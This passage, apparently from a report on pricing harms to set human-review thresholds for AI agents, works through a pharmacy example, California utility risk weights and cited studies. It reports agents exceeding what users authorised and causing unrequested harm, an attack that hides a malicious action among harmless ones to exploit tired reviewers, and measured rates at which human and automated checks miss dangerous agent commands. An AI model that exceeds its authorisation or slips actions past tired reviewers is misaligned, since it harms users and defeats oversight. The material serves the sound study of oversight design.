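People often weight "privacy" or "reliability" in general and pay too little attention to the range of outcomes. If the pharmacy cut the leak's range from 10,000 records to 1,000 and left the outage and financial loss unchanged, the leak's score should fall from 100 to about 10. A manager who still gave it 100 would raise the price of a record from $20 to $200. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), von Nitzsch and Weber varied the ranges and found that people adjusted their weights too little. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) found that direct ratings of importance responded least to the range, swing weights responded more, and explicit trade-offs responded most. The pharmacy can ask about two different ranges and compare the resulting prices per record.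 If the prices differ, it should ask for a direct trade-off, such as how many hours of outage would be as bad as a leak of 1,000 records.

Splitting an attribute into parts tends to increase its total weight. *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) showed that the more detailed parts of a list of objectives received more weight. Suppose the pharmacy replaced "records exposed" with prescriptions, addresses and payment details, and the managers scored them 60, 50 and 40. The same leak would score 150 instead of 100, raising the price of a record from $20 to $30. To correct this, the managers can score the whole leak first and then divide its points among the parts.

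The response scale also affects the weights. *On the Convergence of Multiattribute Weighting Methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 2001) compared five weighting methods in an internet experiment. In theory the methods should have produced the same weights, but they didn't, partly because people picked their answers from a small set of numbers. This matters most when harms differ greatly in size. At $14.2 million, a death is 284 times as bad as losing $50,000, so if the death scores 100, the loss should score about 0.35. A manager who thinks in multiples of five would write 5, which values the death at $1 million. Comparing the death with a loss of several million dollars avoids such small scores.

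Netzer and Srinivasan (2011), in *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences*, tested how well different methods predict people's choices of digital cameras (12 attributes) and laptops (14 attributes). Their own method, which adapts its questions to earlier answers, predicted the choices better than the established methods they tried. The pharmacy can't test its weights this way because its managers will rarely face a real choice between a large leak and a long outage. It has to check the weights by asking the same question in different ways.

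### Why California gave up weights

The California Public Utilities Commission regulates what the state's large gas and electricity companies charge, including for safety work. Its *Phase Two Decision Adopting Safety Model Assessment Proceeding (S-MAP) Settlement Agreement* (2018) required the companies to combine different harms with a multi-attribute value function. Each company chose a range for each harm, converted the amount of harm to a score from 0 to 100, and multiplied the score by a weight. The weight for safety had to be at least 40% unless the company could justify a lower one.

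Four years later, the commission's staff worked out what the weights meant in dollars. Son, Hanes and colleagues (2022), in *Staff Proposal on Phase II Rulemaking 20-07-013*, used the formula

price of a death = (safety weight / safety range) ÷ (financial weight / financial range).

Southern California Edison gave safety a weight of 50% over a range of 0 to 100 deaths, and money a weight of 25% over a range of $0 to $5 billion. These weights implied a price of $100 million per death, roughly ten times the values federal agencies used. Filings by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) and the Sempra companies implied the same figure. If Edison had kept its weights but extended the safety range to 1,000 deaths, the price would have been $10 million. For each minute a customer went without power, Edison's weights implied a cost of $2.50 and PG&E's implied $1.00, and the staff had no way to tell whether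 either was reasonable.

The Sempra companies answered that they had chosen weights to reflect relative importance and had not considered the value of a statistical life. This is the same range bias seen in the experiments, but here it affects plans that customers pay for. The 40% minimum made the bias worse by fixing a weight without regard to any range. Son and colleagues also warned that companies could adjust weights and scales to justify spending they already wanted.

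The scores also did not show whether a project was worth the money, although a company could use them to rank its projects by the reduction in risk score per dollar spent. CPUC's *Phase II Decision Adopting Modifications to the Risk-Based Decision-Making Framework* (2022) replaced the scores with dollar values, starting with PG&E's 2024 filing.

Edison opposed the change, saying that putting a specific value on life raised ethical issues. The commission replied that the old scores had also put a value on life, though less openly. The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, supported the change but pointed out that weights let a company include a harm without first finding its dollar value. The commission accepted this as an advantage, but it is a limited one because any weight implies a dollar value once money is among the attributes.

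An example from the staff, which CPUC reproduces on its website, compares the two methods for an invented event.

| Harm | Range | Weight | Old risk score | New price | Value in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 deaths | 0–100 | 50% | 10 | $10 million each | $200 million |
| 500 million customer-minutes without power | 0–2 billion | 25% | 6.25 | $2.50 each | $1.25 billion |
| $1 billion in financial losses | $0–$2 billion | 25% | 12.5 | $1 per dollar | $1 billion |
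| Total | | | 28.75 | | $2.45 billion |

The two calculations use different trade-offs, although the staff call them equivalent. The old weights imply $40 million per death and $1 per minute without power. Under the new prices, deaths therefore make up 8% of the total instead of 35%, and lost power makes up 51% instead of 22%. Switching to dollars made the results easier to read, but it also changed which harms mattered most.

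For deaths, the commission adopted the US Department of Transportation's value, which was $11.8 million for 2021. A company may choose another value within the US health department's range, then $5.4 million to $17.5 million, if it justifies the choice and shows how it would change the results. Companies can count a serious injury as a quarter of a death or use the Department of Transportation's finer scale. For power cuts, they use a calculator from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that estimates customers' losses by customer type and outage length, though it was not accurate for outages longer than 16 hours. Companies that prefer another model must compare its results with the calculator's. Nobody had found a suitable standard for interruptions to gas supply, so the companies kept the dollar values implied by their old weights.

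The commission also let the companies keep using scaling functions, which can give extra weight to very large losses. In August 2025 it required them to submit unscaled figures, although they may add a scaled set. It also told them to show which projects they would choose with 85%, 90%, 95% and 100% of their forecast budget.

In December 2025, the commission limited a programme for burying power lines to projects with a benefit-cost ratio of at least 1, according to Energy Central (2025). CPUC's *Staff White Paper on Benefit-Cost Ratio Methodology* (2026) shows that the ratio still depends on accounting choices. Suppose a project costs $100 million, prevents $150 million of harm and saves $50 million in maintenance. If the savings count as a benefit, the ratio is 200 / 100, or 2. If they reduce the cost, it is 150 / 50, or 3. A rival project with a ratio of 2.5 would rank above it under the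 first method and below it under the second. The staff recommend counting savings as benefits. They also want companies to measure each project against the protections already in place, so that nobody claims the same reduction in risk twice.

California mistakenly set weights without looking at the prices they implied. When the ranges are chosen carefully, weights and dollar prices contain the same information, and the staff's formula converts one into the other. The pharmacy can use swing weights safely if it shows the managers the price per record and per outage hour before they approve the scores.

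### Surveys about AI harms

Recent surveys about AI collect judgements that could help set harm weights, but they do not ask how much of one harm is equivalent to a given amount of another. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how severe the harm from various AI risks would be over five years, from negligible to catastrophic. The survey covered ten areas, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms, and described in detail what each severity level meant for different kinds of harm. The researchers had therefore already made part of the comparison, because putting a number of deaths and a financial loss at the same level treats them as roughly equal. They acknowledge the difficulty and ask how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression.

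*AI Harmonics* (2025) uses only the order of severity, so it does not need to estimate how much worse one harm is than another. Its illustrative scale ranks harm by who suffers it, from 1 for artists and content creators to 9 for the general public. The numbers are arbitrary and, like OWASP's scores for agents, cannot be used as costs.

In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025), members of the public considered proposed responses to AI harms, such as having schools promote healthy use of generative AI. They rated their agreement with each response from 1 to 7 and marked it as a low, medium or high priority. These ratings are not harm weights either, because a high priority may mean that the harm is serious or that the response would work well. The pharmacy could still borrow from this work by recruiting ordinary customers as well as experts and describing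 each level of harm in detail, then asking about swings between those levels.

### When people disagree

Suppose a pharmacy asks a finance manager, a pharmacist and a patient representative to price a leak of 10,000 records, and they answer $200,000, $400,000 and $3.2 million. The average is about $1.3 million, which is far from all three answers. Before averaging, the pharmacy should check whether the disagreement affects any decision. A $4 review that catches half of harmful exports is worth its cost if the chance of a leak is above 1 in 25,000 at the lowest price, or 1 in 400,000 at the highest. If an export of that size has a 0.2% chance of leaking, all three prices justify a review, and the pharmacy can keep the range instead of choosing one figure.

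If the range does affect a decision, the pharmacy should ask participants for their reasons. The patient representative may expect the records to appear online, while the finance manager expects the recipient to delete them. This disagreement is about facts, and the pharmacy can settle it by pricing the two cases separately. If participants agree on the facts but still disagree about how bad the leak is, someone with authority over the policy has to choose a price and record the range. Some participants may refuse to compare a harm with money, and the pharmacy should record the refusal instead of inventing a score for them.

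Participants may also misstate costs to get the policy they want. A manager whose bonus depends on fast service has a reason to price leaks too low, and a head of security who wants more staff has a reason to price them too high. If five people each believe a leak costs $400,000 but one of them says $10 million, the average rises to $2.32 million while the median stays at $400,000. The median is safer against a single exaggerated answer, but using it also means ignoring a lone participant who has a good reason for a high price. Asking people separately before any discussion makes it harder for a senior manager to steer the group.

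Using a financial loss that participants do not bear can distort the prices. A patient representative who hardly cares whether the pharmacy loses $50,000 may give that swing 1 point. A leak scoring 100 would then cost $5 million, or $500 a record. This price reflects her indifference to the pharmacy's finances as much as her concern about privacy. The pharmacy could describe the $50,000 as an extra $0.25 on each of its 200,000 customers' bills, so that she compares the leak with a cost to people she represents.

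Many of the people an agent can harm, such as relatives named in a customer's file or someone hiding from a violent former partner, will not take part in setting the weights. A patient association or a domestic violence charity can suggest harms that the managers would miss and say which are worst for the people it knows. It may not be neutral when comparing those harms with harms to other groups, so a mixed panel should make that comparison. If the pharmacy can find nobody to represent a group, it should still put a provisional price on the group's losses, because the software treats a blank entry as zero.

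## Reading the prices implied by existing approval policies

An approval policy implies prices for harms, so a deployer can infer those prices from its existing rules and compare them with its price list.

### Inverting the rule

If a deployer follows the review rule and reviews an action, the harm price must be at least the break-even price:

L ≥ c / (e × p).

If it lets the action through, the harm price is at most that amount.

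Two of the pharmacy's approval rules imply prices for errors, assuming for now that a $4 review catches every error. The first rule sends all $50 refunds to a human, and 1% of those refunds are wrong. This implies that a wrong refund costs at least $4 / 0.01, or $400, which is more than 11 times the $35 on the price list. The second rule lets exports of 10,000 records go out unreviewed, and one in 1,000 of those exports causes a leak. This implies that a leak costs at most $4 / 0.001, or $4,000 ($0.40 a record), although the pharmacy earlier priced a leak of that size at about $3.4 million.

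The two rules also conflict. Together they imply that one wrong refund is at least a tenth as bad as leaking 10,000 records, or at least as bad as leaking 1,000. This comparison doesn't depend on the review cost c or the catch rate e, which cancel out if they are the same for both actions.

Several rules about the same harm can narrow its implied price. Suppose the pharmacy reviews emailed files, which have a 0.5% chance of reaching a stranger, but not files sent by chat, which have a 0.1% chance. These two rules imply a price between $800 and $4,000 for a misdirected file. If the pharmacy also doesn't review shared links, which have a 1% chance of the same harm, that rule implies a price of at most $400, so no single price is consistent with all three rules.

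When an action can cause several harms, letting it through without review implies a maximum price for each of them. The account merge has a 0.002% chance of injuring someone, so skipping its $4 review implies that an injury costs at most $200,000, even if the managers never thought about injuries. Reviewing the merge implies only that its harms together justify spending the $4, so it sets no minimum price for any one of them.

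### Converting published policies and cost tables

Published advice on approval gates also implies prices. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, recommends letting agents read data without approval and having one reviewer approve low-risk changes. It recommends stricter approval, which can mean several reviewers, for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Suppose each reviewer independently catches half of harmful actions. The first reviewer stops half of them, and the second stops half of the rest, or a quarter of the total. If a payment has a 1% chance of error and each review costs $4, requiring a second review implies that an error would cost at least $4 / (0.25 × 0.01), or $1,600. A pharmacy that required two reviewers for every payment would be treating a wrong $50 refund as a loss of at least $1,600.

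Some researchers publish the costs they assume. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) tested software that decides which of a coding agent's actions a human should review. The paper's cost table sets an unnecessary review at 1 unit, which is $4 at the pharmacy's review cost.

| Correct label for the action | Cost of letting it run | Cost of sending it to a human |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 ($4) |
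| Needs approval | 5 ($20) | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 ($200) | 1 ($4) |

Turan calls the 50-unit error a catastrophe, but $200 is a low price for one, since the actions that should be blocked include disguised commands to delete files and attempts to send out secrets. The pharmacy's central price for a deleted order table is $9,900, which would need a ratio of about 2,500 to 1. The cost table also assigns no cost to reviewing an action that needs approval, although that review takes staff time too.

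Turan tested the software on 125 actions, chosen to include many hard cases, and found that the lowest-cost policy sent almost everything to a human. Turan acknowledges that the 50:1 ratio was a choice and that it drives this result. The result also depends on the mix of actions. Only 42 of the 125 were safe, while 52 needed approval and 31 should have been blocked. Reviewing all of them costs 73 units, and letting them all run costs 1,810. At the pharmacy, where one action in 1,000 is harmful, reviewing a randomly chosen action would prevent only 0.1% × $200, or $0.20, of expected loss, so the same ratio would not justify random reviews there.

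The correct labels were one person's judgement. To see how much reviewers might disagree, Turan had three AI personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one compliance-minded, label the same actions. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than this. Disagreement also complicates inversion, because two people who treat an action differently may disagree about the price of the harm or about its probability, and we can't tell which from their decisions alone.

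Turan also simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer catches everything up to a set number of reviews, then the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. When the set number was 25, sending 64% of actions to the reviewer let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending all of them let 57% through. An attacker could exploit this by hiding a malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. The attack succeeded 40% of the time when the software sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, and never when it sent 26%.

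Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, so these results show what could happen if reviewers tire this way. If the catch rate fell from 100% to 20%, the minimum price implied by the refund rule would rise from $400 to $2,000.

### How a low catch rate changes the implied price

Anthropic published data in August 2026 on how people use approval prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent. Users approve 97% of prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions start with approval switched off. The 97% figure could still reflect careful review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

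Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to measure how often people miss dangerous commands. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers stopped about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

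These catch rates greatly change the prices implied by the pharmacy's two rules.

| Catch rate | Reviewing refunds implies a wrong refund costs at least | Not reviewing exports implies a leak costs at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $400 | $4,000 ($0.40 a record) |
| 50% | $800 | $8,000 ($0.80 a record) |
| 17% | $2,400 | $23,500 ($2.35 a record) |
| 13.6% | $2,900 | $29,400 ($2.94 a record) |
| 5% | $8,000 | $80,000 ($8 a record) |

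A poor reviewer makes the refund rule harder to defend and the export rule easier to defend. Even at a 5% catch rate, though, the $80,000 is far below the $3.4 million on the price list. At a 13.6% catch rate, reviewing one of the pharmacy's 500 riskier actions would prevent about $4.08 of expected loss, barely more than the review costs.

The same calculation makes switching approval off look less reckless. Suppose a prompt costs a developer $2, the upper estimate based on the extra output of users who see fewer prompts, and one action in 1,000 is dangerous. If a reviewer would catch every dangerous action, switching the prompts off implies that a dangerous action does at most $2,000 of damage. If the reviewer would catch 13.6% of them, the limit is about $14,700. Skipping an automated check is harder to justify. At the pharmacy's assumed $0.02 per check and Anthropic's 89% catch rate, skipping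 it implies a limit of about $22, before counting the cost of actions the check wrongly blocks.

Human review may add little once the automated check is in place. Testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed, or about 5%. If an action still has a one-in-1,000 chance of being dangerous after the check, adding a $4 human review at that catch rate implies a harm price of at least $77,000 per dangerous action.

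### Limits of Anthropic's study

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own code, so they had less reason to worry about damage. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals. Each saw only one swapped prompt, so the study measures how often people notice a single out-of-place command. Testers who approve quickly will see more of the later prompts, which may explain part of the fall from 17% to 5%.

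Anthropic also sells the product that did better. It reports a second comparison, based on real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But the users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, and another AI model graded the harm. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs overall.

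The automated check did somewhat worse in an earlier test. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The company said the check does not replace careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still recommended that people review such changes themselves.

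The pharmacy should therefore not copy the 13.6%. Its staff compare the address on an export with the one on the account, which is probably easier than judging an unfamiliar command. The pharmacy can measure their catch rate by planting test errors, as it would for an automated check.

### Prices implied by government safety rules

Researchers have long compared government safety measures in a similar way. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published estimates for 587 ways of reducing the risk of early death in the United States. The cost per year of life saved ranged from below zero, for measures that save more money than they cost, to over $10 billion.

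| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medical | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Control of toxic substances | $2,800,000 |
| All measures | $42,000 |

A government that adopted all of these measures only to save lives would have paid about 150 times as much per year of life saved for the median toxin control as for the median medical measure. In a follow-up study, Tengs and John Graham calculated that moving the same money to more cost-effective measures could save about 60,200 more lives a year.

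However, a measure's cost is a minimum implied price only if someone adopted the measure. If a government rejected it because of its cost, the cost is a maximum. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, found that nine of the ten most expensive measures were toxin controls that no regulator had put into effect. The most expensive, at $99 billion per year of life, was a control on chloroform from paper mills that no agency had proposed.

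Heinzerling also found that the list counted some measures more than once, including two estimates for controlling arsenic from glass factories, at $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life saved. Part of the spread comes from analysts disagreeing about the same measure, not from governments valuing lives differently. The estimates also left out the benefits of preventing non-fatal illness and damage to nature, so the full cost of a toxin control appears as the price of the lives it saves. A deployer makes the same mistake if it attributes the whole cost of a review to one harm when the review also prevents others.

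Tengs (2002) answered the criticisms in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*. In *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response*, Heinzerling (2002) agreed that a study may include measures that nobody has adopted, but objected to treating them as if someone had. Regulators had never required 79 of the 90 toxin controls in the follow-up study. According to Heinzerling, Tengs cited expert opinion to defend the assumption that firms had adopted some of these voluntarily. If firms had not, there was no spending on them to redirect. Similarly, the pharmacy cannot free any staff time by dropping a review that its staff already skip.

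*When is a Life Too Costly to Save?* (Van Houtven and Cropper, 1996) came closer to a true inversion, because it covered both the measures the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose and those it rejected. It used EPA's estimates of how much banning each of 31 asbestos products would cost and how many cancer cases each ban would prevent. No single price explained every decision. EPA banned asbestos in automatic transmission parts at a cost of $500 million per case avoided, but allowed asbestos packing, where a ban would have cost $43 million per case.

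They therefore estimated the price that best fitted the whole pattern, using the model

probability of a ban = probability that (a × cases avoided + b × cost + other influences) is above zero.

The implied price of a cancer case is −a / b, which came to about $49 million in 1989 dollars. The model correctly predicted 87% of the decisions. A deployer with thousands of logged decisions could fit the same kind of model, using e × p as the number of harms a review would prevent and c as its cost. If a were 240 and b were −0.3 per dollar, the implied harm price would be $800. The method works only if both the risks and the costs vary and people decided case by case. If software had applied a fixed rule, the model would just recover that rule.

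### What inversion cannot show

An implied price describes a policy but doesn't explain the reasons for it. In Resources for the Future's *When Is a Life Too Costly to Save?*, Van Houtven and Cropper note that they had no access to EPA's decision-making and could show only that its choices were consistent with weighing costs and benefits.

A legal duty can make the price implied by a policy much higher than the value the decision-maker places on avoiding the harm. The law on hazardous air pollutants required EPA to protect health without considering cost, but EPA's decisions before 1987 implied a price of about $16 million per cancer case. After a court ruled that year that EPA had considered costs improperly, the implied price rose to $194 million. It seems unlikely that officials had come to see cancer as 12 times as bad. If the law requires a pharmacist to approve certain changes, those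 reviews are not evidence of how the pharmacy values an injury.

Decision-makers may also assume a different probability from the one used to infer the price. EPA's decisions implied a price below $100,000 per case for cancers caused by pesticide residues in food, but about $52 million per case for workers who applied pesticides. Van Houtven and Cropper suggest that officials may not have believed the food estimates, which assumed that residues stayed at the legal maximum until people ate the food.

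An agent's overconfidence has a similar effect because, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show, it lowers the agent's effective threshold. If an agent has a threshold of 92% but overestimates its accuracy by five percentage points, it actually acts alone at 87%. The implied cost of an error then falls from 12.5 to 7.7 times the cost of a review.

An approval policy kept out of habit can imply a price that nobody chose. If the pharmacy's refund errors fell from 1% to 0.1% and it kept the same rule, the minimum implied price would rise from $400 to $4,000. Many deployers also keep a supplier's default settings, which reflect the supplier's judgement more than their own.

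A low implied price may mean that someone else bears the loss. Suppose the pharmacy does not review the household export, which has a 0.2% chance of reaching a stranger. If a review costs $4 and catches half of harmful actions, skipping it implies a harm price of at most $4,000. This is consistent with the pharmacy's own loss of $2,000, but not with the earlier total of $6,000. That total includes $1,500 for the harm to each of the three people in the file, minus the $500 in compensation already counted in the pharmacy's loss. The pharmacy may think the leak would be terrible for these people and still skip the review because they would bear most of the loss.

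### Using contradictions to correct a price list

When an implied price conflicts with the price list, either the rule or the list could be wrong. The pharmacy should first check the probability, the catch rate and the review cost, since an error in any of these can create a false conflict. It should also exclude legally required reviews and use the shadow price of staff time if reviewers are scarce. It can then look for losses missing from the list.

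For refunds, the $400 minimum conflicts with the listed price of $35. Staff might explain that a customer who receives a wrong refund often claims again. If each wrong refund leads to 11 more on average, the full loss is 12 × $35, or $420. The rule is then reasonable and the price list needs correcting. If staff find no such loss, the pharmacy should drop the rule, because each $4 review prevents only $0.35 of expected loss.

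For exports of 10,000 records, the $4,000 maximum conflicts with the listed price of $3.4 million. At the listed price, skipping a review by a perfect reviewer makes sense only if the chance of a leak is below one in 850,000, but the pharmacy's leak rate is one in 1,000. No plausible correction would lower the price to $4,000, so the pharmacy should change the rule and review these exports.

Even without a price list, the managers can ask whether one wrong refund is as bad as leaking 1,000 records. If they think it isn't, they have to change at least one of the two rules, though the comparison doesn't show which.

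The pharmacy should treat an implied price as evidence only if its managers still support the rule after seeing the price. If it copied implied prices straight into its list, the list would justify whatever the pharmacy already does. Suppose the rule requires review of emailed files with a 0.5% chance of reaching a stranger, and reviewers catch half of the errors. The rule then implies that a misdirected file costs at least $1,600. If the managers would keep the rule knowing this, they can raise the bottom of their earlier range of $300 to $8,500 to $1,600. They should also raise the central price of $1,500, which is now below the minimum.

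## Testing how far the review rate depends on the prices

The pharmacy's price for a leaked file ranges from $300 to $8,500, and its price for a deleted order table ranges from $325 to $64,000. How much these ranges matter depends on how many review decisions they change. The review rate is the share of actions whose probability of harm is above the review threshold. Changing a harm's price moves that threshold, which affects only the actions whose probability of harm lies between the old and new thresholds.

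### Counting the actions near the threshold

In the first section's example, 500 of the pharmacy's 10,000 daily actions each have a 1.5% chance of harm, and the rest each have about a 0.03% chance. With a perfect reviewer and a $4 review, the pharmacy would check those 500 at any harm price between about $270 and $13,300. It would check no actions below that range and all 10,000 above it.

Real risks are probably spread more smoothly. Suppose instead that

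share of actions with a risk above p = 0.00001 / p.

The lowest risk is then 1 in 100,000, and one action every ten days is certain to do harm. At a price of $2,000 the threshold is 0.2%, so the pharmacy reviews 0.00001 / 0.002 = 0.5% of its actions, or 50 a day. It reviews five a day at $200 and 500 a day at $20,000.

Economists measure this kind of sensitivity with elasticity, which here is the percentage by which the review rate rises when the harm price rises by 1%. If S(t) is the share of actions above the threshold t, and f(t) is the density of actions at the threshold, then

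elasticity = t × f(t) / S(t).

For the smooth distribution, f(t) is 0.00001 / t², so the elasticity is 1 at every price. In the two-group example, the elasticity is zero at almost every price because no actions lie near the threshold.

A deployer can estimate elasticity from its logs without fitting a distribution. It counts the reviews it would make at two nearby prices and calculates

elasticity ≈ ln(reviews at second price / reviews at first price) / ln(second price / first price).

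The threshold is c / (e × L), so a 1% rise in the catch rate has the same effect on the review rate as a 1% rise in the harm price, and a 1% rise in the review cost has the opposite effect. A pharmacy that guesses its catch rate may therefore get its review rate wrong even if its harm prices are exact.

### What a wrong price costs

The review rate can change a lot without the cost changing much. Suppose the true harm price is $2,000, but the pharmacy sets its threshold using a different figure.

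| Price used | Reviews per day | Cost of reviews | Expected harm | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 5 | $20 | $1,520 | $1,540 |
| $2,000 | 50 | $200 | $1,060 | $1,260 |
| $20,000 | 500 | $2,000 | $600 | $2,600 |

The review rate changes a hundredfold between the first row and the last, but the highest total is about twice the lowest. With the low price, the pharmacy skips 45 reviews that would each have prevented about $10 of harm. With the high price, it adds 450 reviews that each cost $4 and prevent about $1 of harm. Both mistakes involve about $460 of expected harm in total.

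The extra cost of using the wrong price is called regret. To derive it, let N be the number of actions a day, k the constant 0.00001, L the true price, and m the price used divided by the true price. The pharmacy then sets its threshold at c / (m × L). The daily cost of reviews is

N × c × k / threshold = N × k × L × m.

The expected harm from unreviewed actions is L times the sum of their risks. Adding up p × f(p) from the lowest risk, k, to the threshold gives k × ln(threshold / k), so the expected harm is

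N × k × L × [ln(c / (L × k)) − ln m].

Subtracting the total at m = 1 from the total at any other m leaves

regret = N × k × L × (m − 1 − ln m).

Here N × k × L is $200. A price ten times too low gives a regret of $200 × 1.40, or about $280 a day, and a price ten times too high gives $200 × 6.70, or about $1,340. Using double the true price gives a regret of $61 a day, and using half gives $39, which are 5% and 3% of the total.

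Small price errors add little cost because the actions they affect are close to the threshold, where a review prevents about as much loss as it costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a single threshold minimises expected cost for an agent with accurate probabilities, and that a larger systematic bias in those probabilities raises the cost. Their result shows that a wrong threshold raises expected cost, but not by how much. It also applies only if some actions have risks between the right threshold and the wrong one, and for most price errors in the two-group example, none do.

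Large pricing errors can be worse than having no gate. Without any reviews, the pharmacy would lose about $2,500 a day, less than the $2,600 it loses when its price is ten times too high. Reviewers who tire as their workload grows, like the one Turan simulated, would widen the gap. If the pharmacy's reviewers caught every harmful action at 50 reviews a day but only half at 500, the pharmacy would lose about $3,550 a day at the high price.

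### When a price that is too low costs more

With other distributions, underpricing costs more than overpricing. Suppose the agent makes 100 database writes a day, with risks spread evenly between 0 and 2%. The true harm price is again $2,000, and the reviewer is perfect.

| Price used | Reviews per day | Cost of reviews | Expected harm | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 0 | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
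| $2,000 | 90 | $360 | $20 | $380 |
| $20,000 | 99 | $396 | $0.20 | $396 |

Using the low price now costs an extra $1,620 a day, 100 times the extra cost of using the high price. The low price removes 90 worthwhile reviews, while the high price adds only nine reviews because most of these writes already need one.

Elasticity helps predict which mistake is worse. If the share of actions above p is proportional to 1 / p^a, the elasticity is a. The table below gives the regret for three such distributions, each with 50 reviews a day at the correct price.

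| Elasticity | Price ten times too low | Price ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $221 a day | $101 a day |
| 0.5 | $296 a day | $296 a day |
| 1 | $281 a day | $1,339 a day |

For distributions of this form, overpricing is a worse mistake than underpricing when the elasticity is above one-half, and the reverse is true when it is below. Underpricing is also worse for the database writes, which have a different distribution and an elasticity of about 0.11 at the correct price. A deployer whose review rate barely responds to the price therefore has more to lose from setting it too low than too high.

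### Published tests of the review rate

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, varied a harm price for software that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C, which can harm migrating salmon. An expert review costs 1 unit and a false alarm costs 3. As they raised the cost of missing a warm day from 1 to 100 units, the share of days sent to an expert rose from 1.7% to 44.0%, an average elasticity of about 0.7. The share then stayed at 44.0% as the cost rose to 500, so the elasticity over that range was zero.

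The plateau probably occurs because the price covers only one kind of error. The software can miss a warm day only when it predicts a cool one. About 44.6% of the test days were cool, so by the time the cost of a missed warm day reached 100, the rule was probably already sending nearly every predicted cool day to an expert. On predicted warm days the only possible error is a false alarm, and its cost stayed at 3. Similarly, raising the pharmacy's price for a leaked file cannot add reviews of actions that can't leak one.

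Reviews did not reduce the total cost when the price of a miss was low. At 5 units per miss, the policy with reviews cost 0.275 units a day, slightly more than the 0.268 from letting the software decide alone. The policy with reviews cost 19.2% less than the software alone at 10 units per miss and 78.4% less at 100. But that comparison uses software that ignores the difference in costs. Nearly all of the saving was available without an expert, by using software that allowed for the costs and predicted warm days more readily. That software cost 0.596 units a day with no reviews, compared with 0.567 when experts checked 44.0% of days.

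Even at a fixed price, the review rate also depended on how the probability of error was estimated. At a miss cost of 100, a version of Chow's rule that used the software's own confidence reviewed only 31.0% of days and cost 0.416, about 27% less than with the learned risk estimates. The learned estimates were slightly better at ranking errors, but the task required identifying risks near 1%, and the training data covered 1,195 days with only about 98 errors. The pharmacy's lower threshold of 0.2% would require even more data. Yu and colleagues call their costs illustrative and use a simulated reviewer. The prediction task is also easy, since a model that used only the month was more accurate than their software.

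In a model with no differences in risk between actions, the review rate can still depend heavily on price. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the expected cost per action as

cost = c × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + β × a),

where a is the share of actions that go unreviewed, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how far errors spread through other unreviewed actions. When h is below c, the best share is

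a = (c − h) / (2 × β × h),

up to a maximum of 1. With β at 1.5, the book reports that the best unreviewed share falls from 0.78 to 0.08 as h rises from a third of the review cost to four-fifths. The second figure is correct, since (1 − 0.8) / (2 × 1.5 × 0.8) is about 0.08. The first is not, because a ratio of exactly one-third gives 0.67. The printed 0.78 matches a ratio of 0.30. At one-third, a human should check a third of the actions, not the fifth that the book recommends.

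The formula also gives the cost of using the wrong ratio. If the true ratio is 0.30 and a deployer uses 0.80, it reviews 92% of actions instead of 22%, and its total cost rises by about 30%. Using 0.30 when the true ratio is 0.80 raises the cost by about 58%. These results depend just as much on β. At a ratio of 0.30, doubling β to 3 raises the best review rate from 22% to 61%, while halving it to 0.75 lowers the rate to zero. According to the book, nobody has estimated these parameters, so its figures give little indication of how often a real agent needs checking.

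The review rate becomes much less sensitive to price when the reviewer redoes the task instead of approving or refusing it. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models a junior agent that can pass a task to a more reliable senior one. Ignoring the cost of the junior agent's remaining steps, it should do so when its chance of success is below

q − γ / L,

where q is the senior agent's chance of success and γ is the cost of passing the task on. If q is 95% and γ is $4, the junior agent should pass on tasks with a risk above 7% at a harm price of $200, 5.2% at $2,000, and 5.02% at $20,000. The threshold never falls below 5% because the senior agent fails that often itself. With the pharmacy's smooth distribution, a hundredfold rise in price would increase the number of tasks passed on from about 1.4 to 2.0 a day.

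### Decision curves

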